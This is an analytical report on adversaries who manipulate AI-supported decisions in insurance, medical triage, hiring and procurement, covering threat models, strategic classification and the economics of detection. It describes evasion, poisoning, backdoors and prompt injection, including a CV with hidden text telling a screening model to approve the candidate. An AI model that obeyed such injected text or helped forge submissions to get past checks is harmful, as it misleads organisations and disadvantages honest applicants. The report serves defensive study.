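# Adversaries Who Want a Specific Wrong Decision from an AI System

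## What it means to want one particular wrong decision

Targeted manipulation of an AI system is an attempt to make the system reach one particular wrong decision that benefits the manipulator. A claimant wants an insurer to pay for a loss that never happened. A patient wants a higher place on a surgical waiting list than the illness justifies, a job applicant wants an interview without the skills, and a company wants to win a public contract with the weaker bid. Each of them faces an AI-supported decision, which is one that an AI system makes or that a person makes by relying on the system's score, ranking, summary or recommendation. They would mostly prefer the system to keep deciding everyone else's case correctly, and none of them wants it to break down.

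The subject belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of people who tamper with the data that learning systems take in. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces that field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a filter and keep it readable. The spammer wanted one particular wrong decision, which was for the filter to let his message through. He did not care how the filter treated other people's mail, and he gained nothing if the whole mail service went down.

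### One claim, from upload to payment

A storm cuts the power to a house in Adelaide, and the owner claims AUD 250 for spoiled food. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* gives this example and describes Project Nemo, a system the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 for food-spoilage claims of up to AUD 500. In an adversarial version of this example, the storm was real but the food never spoiled.

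The claim begins as a submission, the material that an interested party gives to the system. The claimant controls all of it except documents that someone else wrote, such as a shop's receipt, which the claimant and the writer both influence.

The next step is extraction. For simple claims of this general type, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, software reads the text of uploaded invoices, and AI models then check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the insurer's policy data. An ordinary claimant cannot access the software but chooses what it reads. Only an insider or an intruder could change the policy data.

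Then the system assesses the claim. In Nemo, separate AI agents (programs that each carry out one task) check whether the policy covers the loss, whether a weather event matches it, and whether there are signs of fraud. Another agent calculates the payment. The weather record differs from the receipt in provenance (where information came from and who could have altered it), because the claimant did not write the weather record. The people who can directly influence the assessment are the developers, the model suppliers, and whoever maintains the models' training data.

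Many systems turn an assessment into an outcome with a decision threshold, the score at which the outcome changes. For example, an insurer might pay a claim immediately if a model puts the probability that it is valid above 0.90, send it to a claims handler if the probability is between 0.40 and 0.90, and propose rejecting it if the probability is lower. (These numbers are invented.) Managers set the thresholds, so the claimant can't change them but can try to get a score in the range that leads to the outcome they want.

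The last stage is human sign-off. In Nemo, one agent summarizes what the others decided and a person then makes the payment decision, all within five minutes of filing. A dishonest handler could knowingly approve a bad claim at this stage, and an honest one could be misled because the summary repeats any false facts in the submission. Some claims never reach a person. Allianz's German pet insurance business processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. In Australia, Allianz escalates potential rejections to experienced handlers. This treats customers decently, but an insurer that reserved its closest review for rejections would give less scrutiny to false claims the system had already accepted.

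### Manipulation, attack and error

In this report, a decision is wrong if applying the organisation's own rules to the true facts would have led to a different one. Suppose the insurer wrongly pays the AUD 250. If the claimant invented the spoilage, this was targeted manipulation. If the software misread a date, or the claimant honestly confused two power cuts, it was ordinary error, which nobody tried to cause. An untargeted attack is an attempt to make the system err in any way, as when someone with a grudge against the insurer feeds it corrupted documents without caring which claims go wrong.

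The payment and the beneficiary, the person or organisation that gains from the wrong decision, look the same in all three cases. The beneficiary need not have caused that decision. A customer may gain from a repairer's inflated invoice without knowing about it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, does not cover errors that no adversary caused. That is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but an insurer that discovers a wrong payment does not yet know whether an attack caused it.

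People also change what a system sees of them for legitimate reasons. Strategic classification studies decision rules when people spend money or effort to change their data and get a better result. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik gives the example of college applicants, who can misreport their record or pay for test preparation, and argues that the mathematics is essentially the same as for an attack. The moral and practical difference lies in the outcome. If the preparation made the applicant a stronger student, admission may be the right decision, and in that case the applicant has not manipulated the system.

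### The two objectives

Both kinds of adversary choose a change to a submission, within what they can afford. They differ in what they try to make large. The untargeted attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta:\;c(\delta)\le\varepsilon}\; \bigl[\,1-p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\,\bigr]$$

and the targeted manipulator solves

$$\max_{\delta:\;c(\delta)\le\varepsilon}\; p_\theta(y^{*}\mid x+\delta).$$

Here *x* is the honest submission, written as a list of features such as date, amount and type of loss, and *δ* is the change, so the system receives *x + δ*. A model with learned settings *θ* gives an output the probability *p<sub>θ</sub>*( · | *x + δ*) given the altered submission. The correct output is *y*, and the output the adversary has chosen is *y\**. The function *c(δ)* is the cost of the change, and *ε* is the adversary's limit on that cost. The first formula maximises the probability of any error,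 and the second maximises the probability of one chosen output. Vorobeychik draws the same contrast in terms of prediction error, with the targeted attacker minimising the distance from the desired answer and the untargeted attacker maximising the distance from the true one.

Suppose a model gives an invalid claim a 0.70 probability of rejection, 0.25 of referral to an investigator and 0.05 of approval, and a change to the documents shifts these to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. By the first formula the change is a success, because the probability of error has risen from 0.30 to 0.55. By the second it achieves nothing, because the probability of approval is still 0.05, and the claimant now probably faces an investigator. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that when one output is good for the attacker and several are bad,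 the attacker doesn't want just any wrong output. The targeted problem can also be harder, because an untargeted attacker can push a case across the nearest boundary, while the output a manipulator wants may lie further away.

When a system has only two outputs, the formulas become equivalent, since an invalid claim that is not rejected is approved. The two adversaries then differ in which cases they care about. Biggio and Roli distinguish attack specificity, which concerns whose case goes wrong, from error specificity, which concerns which wrong output results. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced the second term. Researchers have used "targeted" for either one, which causes some confusion. The claimant in Adelaide is specific in both senses, wanting this particular claim approved. An untargeted attacker would be equally satisfied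 if a stranger's valid claim were rejected.

The second formula treats every output other than *y\** alike, although a claimant surely fears an investigation more than a plain rejection. A fuller account would give each outcome its own value in a utility matrix. The cost function is also crude. Vorobeychik calls the usual choices highly stylized, and the distance measures common in image research have little to do with the price of a forged receipt.

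### Who the manipulator is

A threat model sets out what a defender assumes about an adversary. The standard version covers the adversary's goal, knowledge, and capabilities or access. It usually includes the need to stay unnoticed within one of these, for instance as a constraint that keeps the altered submission similar to ordinary ones. Here that need should be a separate part, because an insurer that notices the fraud a month later can demand its money back.

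In security terms the goal is an integrity violation, which Biggio and Roli distinguish from an availability violation by whether normal operation survives.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by how much the adversary knows, from white-box attacks, where the adversary knows the model and its training data in full, to black-box attacks, where the adversary knows little or nothing beyond the answers the system returns. Most claimants and applicants are near the black-box end. Biggio and Roli object that no adversary really has "zero knowledge", since anyone who uses a system knows what task it performs and has some idea of what it reads. A repair shop that submits hundreds of invoices a year also sees hundreds of decisions, and can learn things from them that a one-time claimant cannot.

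Access varies more. The claimant controls one submission, a supplier may control the model, and an employee may control the training data or the final signature. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) cautions that research often treats attackers' knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent, and notes that attackers act only when the benefit exceeds the cost.

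*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, sorts adversaries by who they are. In its classification, patients may falsify data to get priority on a surgery waitlist, and practitioners may steer a model towards unnecessary treatment that they can bill for. The table extends that approach to the other settings. Its remaining entries follow from each party's incentives and are not estimates of how often anyone acts on them.

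| Setting | Outside party | Insider | Operator of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Claimant, repairer or clinic: payment of an invalid or inflated claim | Claims handler: payment to an accomplice | Insurer: rejection of a valid but expensive claim |
| Medical triage | Patient: more priority than the illness warrants | Clinician: priority for a favoured patient, or needless treatment that earns fees | Hospital: a low urgency rating that flatters its waiting-time figures |
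| Hiring | Applicant: a shortlist place without the required skills | Recruiter: a shortlist place for a friend | Employer: rejection of a qualified person for a reason it could not state openly |
| Procurement | Bidder: the top score for a weaker bid | Official: an award to a preferred supplier | Purchasing body: apparent support for a choice it had already made |

The last column is easy to forget because threat models are normally written to protect the operator. Chang and colleagues think that outside organisations such as health insurers may have the strongest financial motive to manipulate healthcare AI, but usually have little access to the models. An insurer that runs its own claims system has both. If it openly adopts a strict threshold, it is setting a policy. Its conduct becomes manipulation only when it uses the system to get decisions that its own stated rules forbid.

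### Four routes to the wrong decision

Evasion means changing the input to a trained model so that the model misjudges it. It need not be sophisticated. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks for US state agencies. People used masks, deepfakes and pictures of others to try to claim unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had used none of the optimisation common in the research literature.

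Prompt injection means placing text in a submission to change how a language model processes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a CV with hidden text that tells a screening model to approve the candidate. He explains that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. Text that tells the model what to do is instruction injection. Data injection instead plants facts, such as skills or figures, which the system reads as part of the record.

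Poisoning means altering the data a model learns from so that it later makes the errors the manipulator wants. This is harder than altering one submission, because the manipulator has to predict how the developer's training on the altered data will affect the model. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that poisoning is much of a threat to payment-fraud detection, because outsiders generally cannot access the training set, and even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough transactions to influence the model.

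A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when an input carries a chosen feature. Poisoning is one way to create one. On inputs without the feature, the model performs about as well as it did before the backdoor was added, so backdoors suit a manipulator who wants the model to keep working normally on all other inputs.

### Twenty claims in ten thousand

Suppose an insurer's AI system decides 10,000 claims in a year and wrongly approves 200 of them by ordinary error. Ignoring wrongful rejections, it is right 9,800 times, or 98.0%. If a manipulator gets it to approve 20 more invalid claims that it would otherwise have rejected, wrong approvals rise to 220 and accuracy falls to 97.8%.

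That result would disappoint an untargeted attacker who wanted to hurt the insurer, but it is a complete success for the manipulator, partly because the drop is so small. Allianz has management dashboards that compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes so that staff can spot deviations early. Staff could easily mistake a fall of 0.2 percentage points for a slightly odd year, unless the twenty claims have something in common that a statistical test can detect. Vassilev and colleagues similarly note that standard performance measures usually reveal poisoning that degrades the whole model, whereas targeted poisoning changes the output on only a few cases.

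The manipulator also has reasons to want the system to do well. An insurer lets software pay claims quickly, or lets a handler approve them based on a summary, because the system has a good record. If accuracy fell to 80%, managers would add reviewers, move the thresholds or switch the system off, and whatever the manipulator had learned about getting claims through would lose its value. Wrongly rejected customers would also complain to the insurer, whereas someone paid for a false claim has no reason to.

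The manipulator should want the system to be accurate only up to a point, because the 200 ordinary errors help hide the manipulated approvals. An investigator who picks a wrong approval at random has only a one-in-eleven chance of picking a manipulated one. If the insurer cut its ordinary errors to five and the manipulator still got twenty claims through, that chance would rise to four in five.

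## How the attacker's preferences change the mathematics

Someone who wants one particular wrong decision has to work out whether it is worth the price. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, built a game around that calculation, and much of the later work on the subject starts from it. The decision-maker, whom they call Jury, publishes a rule *f* that gives each person 1 (accept) or −1 (reject) on the basis of features *x*. The person, called Contestant, sees the rule and can change the features to *x′* at a cost *c(x, x′)* that both players know. Contestant then chooses

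$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x'}\;\bigl[\,f(x')-c(x,x')\,\bigr].$$

Acceptance is worth 2 on this scale, the distance from −1 to 1. A person the rule already accepts leaves their features unchanged. A person it rejects finds the lowest-cost change that would bring acceptance and makes it only if it costs less than 2. Jury knows this in advance and looks for a rule whose decisions, after people have made their changes, match the correct decisions for their original features.

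Hardt and colleagues open with the example of the number of books in a household, which studies have linked to children's success at school. If a school selected pupils on that basis, parents could buy books and leave them unread. But these parents have nothing against the school, and both sides are pleased when a good student gets in. They therefore think that zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are a poor model of the problem.

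### A threshold of 70

Suppose a public programme pays a $1,500 grant to anyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, and that falsifying the paperwork costs an applicant $100 for each extra point. (An expected fine for getting caught would add to that cost.) An applicant whose true score is 60 spends $1,000 on ten extra points and gains $500 overall. An applicant at 50 would have to spend $2,000, so they don't cheat. Everyone less than 15 points below the threshold does cheat, and they all stop at 70 because further points would cost money and bring nothing.

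Suppose 600 people apply, with true scores spread evenly from 40 to 100, ten people to a point. The 300 with true scores above 70 deserve the grant, but the programme gives it to 450 people, because the 150 with true scores between 55 and 70 have paid to qualify.

The programme can respond by raising the threshold to 85. Getting to 85 costs less than $1,500 only for people who really score above 70, so once everyone has moved, the programme pays exactly the 300 people it should. Hardt and colleagues generalise this to cases where the cost of a change is the price of the new position minus the value of the old one, as with books. They prove that a threshold on that price scale then works as well for Jury as any other rule, and they give an efficient algorithm that finds a nearly optimal threshold from labelled examples. For arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so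 a fast general method probably doesn't exist. In tests on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even when there was little manipulation and the assumed costs were inaccurate.

### Who pays for the higher threshold

The 150 qualified applicants who score between 70 and 85 now have to falsify their paperwork to get the grant they already deserved. They spend $750 each on average, or $112,500 in total, which is exactly what the 150 unqualified applicants spent when the threshold was 70. The higher threshold has therefore shifted the cost of manipulation to qualified applicants without reducing it. Those who refuse to falsify anything do even worse, because they get no grant.

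Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden, and define it as the average minimum cost that a qualified person must pay for acceptance:

$$B_{+}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x')\;\Big|\;y=1\Bigr].$$

Here *y* = 1 means that the person is qualified. In the grant example, the average burden on the 300 qualified applicants rises from zero to $375. Milli and colleagues assume that improving one's prospects costs more the further one goes, and that worsening them is free. Under those conditions, they prove that any threshold more accurate than the one the institution would choose without manipulation also increases the burden. The most accurate threshold is therefore an extreme choice, and they argue that most institutions should settle somewhere below it. In the grant example, a threshold of 77.5 halves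 the wrong payments, from 150 to 75, and imposes an average burden of about $94, a quarter of what 85 would impose. An uneven spread of scores would change those proportions.

The burden also falls unequally. If each point costs some people $200 instead of $100, a qualified applicant at 75 would have to spend $2,000 to reach 85 and will give up, while someone with the same score who pays $100 per point spends $1,000 and gets the grant. Milli and colleagues prove that raising the threshold widens the gap in burden between two groups when one group faces higher costs. Under a mild condition on costs, they prove the same when one group's qualified members tend to have lower scores. They illustrate the second case with 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, and raising the lending threshold widened the gap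 in burden. The scores are real, but Milli and colleagues assumed a flat cost per point for improving them.

All this assumes that people respond as the model predicts. Podimata's survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that applicants seldom have full information about the rule, although most of the research assumes they do. Withholding the rule isn't much of a solution. Outsiders can often infer it from past decisions, and people will try to manipulate a rule they can't see, as *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) found evidence in user studies that people respond to such rules with systematic biases. Their analysis shows that these biases can leave the decision-maker better or worse off than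 fully rational manipulation would.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a defence designed for rational applicants can fail when applicants behave like ordinary people. In over-defence, the institution raises its threshold to counter manipulation that doesn't happen. If nobody in the grant example doctored anything, raising the threshold from 70 to 85 would turn away 150 qualified people without keeping out any unqualified ones. In under-defence, applicants manipulate more than is rational. An applicant who scores 65 and dreads rejection might spend $2,000 to win $1,500, and would then pass even the threshold of 85.

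### False reports and real improvement

An applicant could also spend the $100 a point on training that makes the higher score deserved, as test preparation sometimes does. Raising the threshold then punishes behaviour the programme should want. The classical model can't represent real improvement, because it holds each person's true qualification fixed and treats every change as manipulation.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming, which changes only the prediction, from improvement, which also changes the true quality. Their example is a software company that screens applicants partly on open-source contributions, the code people write for freely shared projects. Applicants learn of this and contribute more. This is improvement if contributing makes them better engineers, but gaming if skilled engineers simply tend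 to contribute more. The company's past records would show the same correlation in either case, so a model can predict skill very well from those records without helping the company tell which is true.

The company needs to know how skilled this applicant would be if she had contributed more, given what she was like before, which is a counterfactual question. Miller and colleagues therefore measure the improvement from a rule as the average true quality after people respond to it minus the average before. They prove that finding rules with positive improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause which. Checking whether a rule uses only causal features isn't enough to tell whether it improves people, because a rule that uses other features can also do so. For example, a coding test measures skill and doesn't create it, but if studying is the easiest way to get a better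 mark, a rule based on the test can still produce better engineers.

Researchers have more recently tried to build this into the choice of rule. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies classifiers for settings where the same change can be partly gaming and partly improvement. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the example of a car insurer whose pricing model uses the number of safety features and the colour of the car. Fitting more safety features lowers both the predicted risk and the real one, but choosing another colour lowers only the prediction. If the insurer predicts from the causes of claims alone, customers can't get a cheaper policy by changing things that have no effect on risk. Kühne and colleagues show that, for two common kinds of customer objective, the insurer can do at least as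 well by also using certain other features whose relationship to the outcome customers cannot disturb. The insurer doesn't need to know exactly what customers want, but it does need to know which features they can change.

These results concern real changes, but a customer can also lie about a car's safety features. In causal terms, the number of features written on the form and the number in the car are separate variables, and a lie changes only the first, so it makes the car no safer. The insurer then has to check whether the entry is true, which it can do with a photograph or a garage's record if their provenance is good. The attic full of books falls between a real improvement and a lie. The books are real and the parents report them truthfully, but the child is no better a student. If the school's rules say to count books, admitting the child is the correct decision under those rules,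 and the fault lies with whoever wrote them.

### The same 15 points in other hands

Suppose an intruder can shift the score of any of the 600 grant applicants by up to 15 points in either direction, and wants to cause as many wrong decisions as possible. With the threshold at 70, the intruder lifts the 150 people just below it and pushes down the 150 just above it, which makes 300 errors. Raising the threshold to 85 doesn't help, because the intruder can then push all 300 qualified applicants below it. No threshold gets the number of errors under 300. A threshold of 85 left no errors when self-interested applicants could move their scores by the same 15 points, but only because they all pushed in the same direction.

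*Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) applies this idea to neural networks with many possible outputs. It represents the opponent's preferences as a utility matrix *u(y, ŷ)*, which gives the opponent's gain when the correct output is *y* and the model's output is *ŷ*. For an insurance claim, the matrices of a general adversary and a dishonest claimant might look like this, with each cell listing the gains from reject, refer and approve in that order.

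| Correct decision | General adversary's gain | Claimant's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Refer | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Approve | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The general adversary gains from six kinds of error and the claimant from two. Each chooses the change $\delta_u$ that brings them the most, from the same set Δ of permitted changes. Δ limits how far they can go, but there is no penalty for each point of change here, so the two are equally strong and differ only in what they want.

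A defender rarely knows the matrix exactly. Ehrenberg and colleagues therefore let the defender write down an incentive uncertainty set *U*, containing every matrix that seems plausible, and train the model for the worst of them:

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{u\in U}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(y,\,f(x+\delta_u)\bigr)\bigr],\qquad \delta_u=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,u\bigl(y,\,f(x+\delta)\bigr).$$

The loss *ℓ* is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. If *U* holds only a matrix of zeros, the opponent has no reason to change anything, and the formula reduces to ordinary training with no defence. If *U* holds every possible matrix with values between 0 and 1, the formula becomes full adversarial training, because the general adversary gains from every error that any other opponent could want. Strategic training covers everything between the two. In practice, a program searches for the small change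 to each training example that makes the opponent's preferred wrong output most probable, then adjusts the model to give the right output anyway.

### What knowing the target is worth

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, and ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. Attackers could alter each pixel very slightly. Ehrenberg and colleagues first trained a model adversarially to resist every kind of error. It classified 79.8% of unaltered photographs correctly, 45.5% against a general adversary, and an average of 69.9% against adversaries who had one target for each class, such as wanting every dog labelled a cat. A normally trained model classified 93.1% of unaltered photographs correctly, 13.3 percentage points more, but none under attack.

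They then trained models against a known one-target opponent. The table gives average results for a random sample of such opponents, so its score for adversarial training differs slightly from the 69.9% average.

| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered photographs | One-target opponent | General adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.8% | 68.6% | 45.5% |
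| Strategic training, target known | 90.6% | 76.6% | 30.2% |

Defenders who knew the target gained 8 points against the opponent and nearly 11 on unaltered photographs. When Ehrenberg and colleagues grouped one-target opponents by difficulty, the average gain ranged from about 6 points against the hardest to about 10 against the easiest. The easy opponents were mostly those who wanted unlikely confusions, such as a dog labelled as a truck. Adversarial training also prepares the model for all the likely confusions, which leaves it weaker in the few places where this opponent will attack.

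Knowing the opponent's goal only vaguely helped the defender less. When the defender knew only that the opponent wanted the system to mistake animals for vehicles or vehicles for animals, strategic training scored 73.4% against the worst such opponent, compared with 67.4% for adversarial training. For opponents who wanted confusions within a category, the figures were 52.5% and 49.6%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by about a percentage point.

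Their experiment closest to a claim or a bid is probably the one in which the opponent ranks the classes and gains from any move up the ranking, like a seller who wants an item to pass for a better one. Strategic training scored 61.0% there against 58.5% for adversarial training, a rather small gain. This opponent sometimes helps the defender, because a seller whose good item the model has underrated pushes the label towards the correct one. Honest claimants who add documents to overturn a mistaken rejection help in the same way.

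### When the defender guesses wrong

Training a model for one target is risky if the adversary isn't the expected one. In the last column of the table, such a model got 30.2% right against a general adversary, 15.3 percentage points less than the adversarially trained model. One hedge is to train mostly against the expected adversary and some of the time against others. More hedging gave more protection against the worst unexpected one-target adversary, but never as much as adversarial training did.

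The defender fares worse when the attacker knows which errors it has ignored. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this with VGG, another image network, which they had trained to resist only confusions between animals and vehicles. An attacker who aimed at all the other confusions cut its accuracy to 23.8%, while an adversarially trained model kept 46.4%. An insurer that prepared only for wrongful approvals would be similarly exposed to an attacker who wanted wrongful rejections, as an unscrupulous competitor might.

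A defender can sometimes learn an attacker's preferences from earlier attacks. This was trivial when the model was normally trained, because the attacks succeeded and the model's wrong answer was the target. When the model was adversarially trained, many attacks failed, and its answers identified the target in only 54.2% of attacks by one-target opponents. Ehrenberg and colleagues identified the target every time when they had the exact changes to the pixels.

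In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) prove a limit on such inference for linear models. An observed attack cannot determine the attacker's knowledge, capability and objective, because whatever one assumes about any two of them, some version of the third makes the attack the best available choice. For example, an attacker with modest aims and great freedom can produce the same attack as one with large aims and little freedom. Even so, defences built against the attackers their method inferred gained about 90–100% of the robustness they would have gained from knowing the true attacker. That may well be enough for building a defence, but an investigator couldn't use it to establish what a particular person wanted. Choi and colleagues tested only simple models. Their method, like the pixel comparison, also needs the original input alongside the altered one, and an insurer holding a false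 claim hardly ever has the honest version.

### From photographs to paperwork

Ehrenberg and colleagues worked only with image benchmarks, using CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 and a set of German road signs. They leave text to future work, and their percentages don't carry over to claims or résumés. A limit on how far each pixel may change has no real counterpart in a document, where changing one digit can double a payment. Their simulated attackers also had access to the model itself, which most claimants don't.

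Later work has closed only part of this gap. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) extends strategic training to multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. In its illustrated example, most unqualified cases could still game a model trained with an earlier strategic method, and the new method put the decision boundary further from them. Baxi, Xu and colleagues did experiment with text in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026). Among résumés of similar quality, self-promotional wording that added no qualifications improved an applicant's ranking when few people used it, but the benefit collapsed when many did. Neither the threshold model nor the utility matrix accounts for this, because both treat each person's result as independent of what others submit, whereas applicants compete for a limited number of places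 on a shortlist.

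## When manipulation pays

In the grant example, an applicant whose paperwork showed 70 points was certain to get $1,500. Someone who sends an insurer a false claim has no such certainty, because the system may reject it anyway and an investigator may catch the lie. A simple formula for the average value of an attempt is

$$V = p(1-q)G - qF - c.$$

Here *p* is the chance that the manipulation works if nobody detects it, *q* is the chance of detection, *G* is the gain, *F* is the penalty and *c* is the cost of trying. Detection cancels the gain, and the penalty applies whether or not the attempt would have worked. The attempt pays on average as long as *q* is below the break-even rate

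$$q^{*}=\frac{pG-c}{pG+F}.$$

Suppose a false claim costs $20 to prepare, has a 30% chance of bringing in $5,000 if it goes undetected, and carries a $10,000 penalty if it is detected. With no detection, the claim is worth $1,480 on average. Each percentage point of detection reduces that by $115, including $100 in expected penalties, so the claim breaks even at a detection rate of about 13%. If an insurer catches one such claim in ten, the claimant still makes an average profit of $330.

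*F* should be the average penalty that detected claimants actually pay. Feess et al. think it likely that only a small share of the insurance fraud that companies detect reaches the courts. If one detected claimant in ten pays the $10,000 and the others only lose the claim, *F* averages $1,000 and the break-even rate rises to 59%.

### Nothing to lose

If *F* is zero and the other numbers stay the same, the break-even detection rate is 98.7%. A job applicant who expected rejection anyway is roughly in this position, since getting caught leads only to the same rejection. An attempt is still worth $730 if the employer detects half of all manipulation, and $130 if it detects 90%.

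An applicant with a real chance of succeeding honestly has more to lose by manipulating. Suppose honesty would give someone a 20% chance of the same $5,000 prize, manipulation would raise it to 30%, and detection would reduce it to zero. The honest application is worth $1,000, and manipulation is better only if the employer detects it less than 32% of the time. A moderate detection rate therefore deters applicants who might have succeeded honestly, but not those with almost no chance. An employer could also bar people it catches from applying again, but that matters only to people who would want to reapply.

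### Repetition, resale and rivals

If a repair shop deals with the same insurer every week and would lose $200,000 of honest business by getting caught, a detection rate of 0.7% is enough to make the $5,000 fraud unprofitable. But repeated dealings also let the shop practice. If practice doubles its chance of success to 60%, and it faces only the original $10,000 penalty, the break-even detection rate rises from 13% to 23%. People who can come back under new names also get practice, and they have no reputation to protect. If nobody detects them, five independent attempts with a 30% chance each give an 83% chance of at least one success.

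An attacker can learn more from a rejection when the system reveals more about its decision. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook filters spam through four layers, which look for automation, illegitimate accounts, abnormal activity and forbidden content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked the post, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The paper also analyses a 2021 contest in which seven phishing detectors returned a probability after every attempt. With that much feedback, four teams got all ten test pages past all seven detectors.

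The contest also shows how hard it is to estimate *c*. The winning team of two used only 320 queries but took all 42 days, while one person using 608 queries had finished by day 12. The winners deliberately waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their work. An insurer that gives only a yes or no after three weeks makes learning much slower, but it can't always say so little. *Extracting Incentives From Black-Box Decisions* (Shavit and Moses, 2019) points out that US law requires credit raters to tell consumers up to four key factors that hurt their score.

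Intermediaries can spread the cost of developing a method across many clients. Nobody would spend $20,000 on a method for a single claim worth $1,500 on average, but a seller with 1,000 clients can recover the money at $20 each. If a client is caught, the seller keeps the fee and the client usually bears the penalty. However, reuse makes a method easier to detect, because a defender who recognises one copy can look for the rest. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 instances of text meant to influence language models, most of them from a small number of recurring templates.

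Generative tools reduce *c*, but this hardly matters in the main example, where cutting the cost from $20 to $1 moves the break-even rate from 12.9% to 13.0%. The effect is much larger when the prize is small. A false claim for $250 with a 30% chance of success is worth at most $75, so a forged receipt isn't worth buying for $100, but it may be worth making for $1. The tools may also raise *p*. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), a paper on phishing, notes that language models can produce persuasive, high-quality text in various languages at minimal cost.

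When only one competitor can win, each one's chance of success depends on what the others do. Suppose five equally good bidders compete for a contract that would bring a profit of $100,000. Each has a 20% chance, and manipulating a bid would raise one bidder's chance to 40% if the others stayed honest. If all five manipulate their bids, each is back at 20% and has gained nothing from the effort, much as self-promotion in résumés stopped working once many applicants used it. But if each bidder's chance is proportional to the apparent strength of the bid, a bidder who stops while the other four continue has only a 9% chance. Manipulation is therefore worth about $11,400 to a bidder when the other four do it, compared with $20,000 when they are honest. However, having rivals makes detection more likely, because a losing bidder has a reason to complain.

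### How often to check at random

Suppose an insurer checks a random share *r* of all claims, and a check exposes a false claim with probability *d*. The detection rate is then *rd*, and checks deter a claimant who only cares about money if

$$r \;\ge\; \frac{pG-c}{d\,(pG+F)}.$$

With the original numbers and checks that expose 80% of false claims, the insurer has to check about 16% of claims to deter manipulation. The required share rises from 0.7% for a $250 claim to 75% for a $50,000 claim, so a flat rate would waste checks on small claims and fail to deter large ones. Without a penalty, random checks of this quality wouldn't deter manipulation even if the insurer checked every $5,000 claim, because the attempt would still be worth $280. The insurer would have to improve the checks, make manipulation less likely to work, or find some penalty.

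If the insurer checks only the claims it is about to pay, people whose false claims the system rejects never face a penalty. The value of an attempt becomes *p*[(1 − *q*)*G* − *qF*] − *c*, and the break-even rate rises to 33%. The insurer would then need to check 41% of the claims it is about to pay.

Checks can be more efficient when they follow warning signs. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2008) show that the optimal strategy is to refer claims to a special investigation unit when certain fraud indicators appear, and in their model these referrals also deter fraud. This works well when claimants can't control the indicators. But a manipulator who learns that the insurer looks closely at round amounts, for example, will avoid them, and has no way to avoid a random check. So an insurer probably needs some random checks, even if it puts most of its effort into suspicious claims.

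When checks deter false claims, they look pointless. If a check costs $100 and has an 80% chance of stopping a false $5,000 payment, it pays for itself only when at least 2.5% of the claims about to be paid are false. Once claimants expect to be checked and stop cheating, every check loses money, and a manager who judges each one by what it finds will cut them, which makes cheating profitable again. To prevent this, the insurer has to commit to a checking rate in advance and keep to it even in years when the checks find almost nothing.

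### Why an insurer may tolerate exaggeration

Sometimes an insurer can't verify a claim at a reasonable cost, such as how badly a claimant's neck hurts. Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, divides the subject into costly verification, where the insurer can pay to learn the truth, and costly falsification, where the claimant spends resources on inflating a claim. Crocker and Morgan (1998), in *Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, developed the falsification model for insurance. The insurer's main tool in this model is the contract, which sets how the payment rises with the amount claimed.

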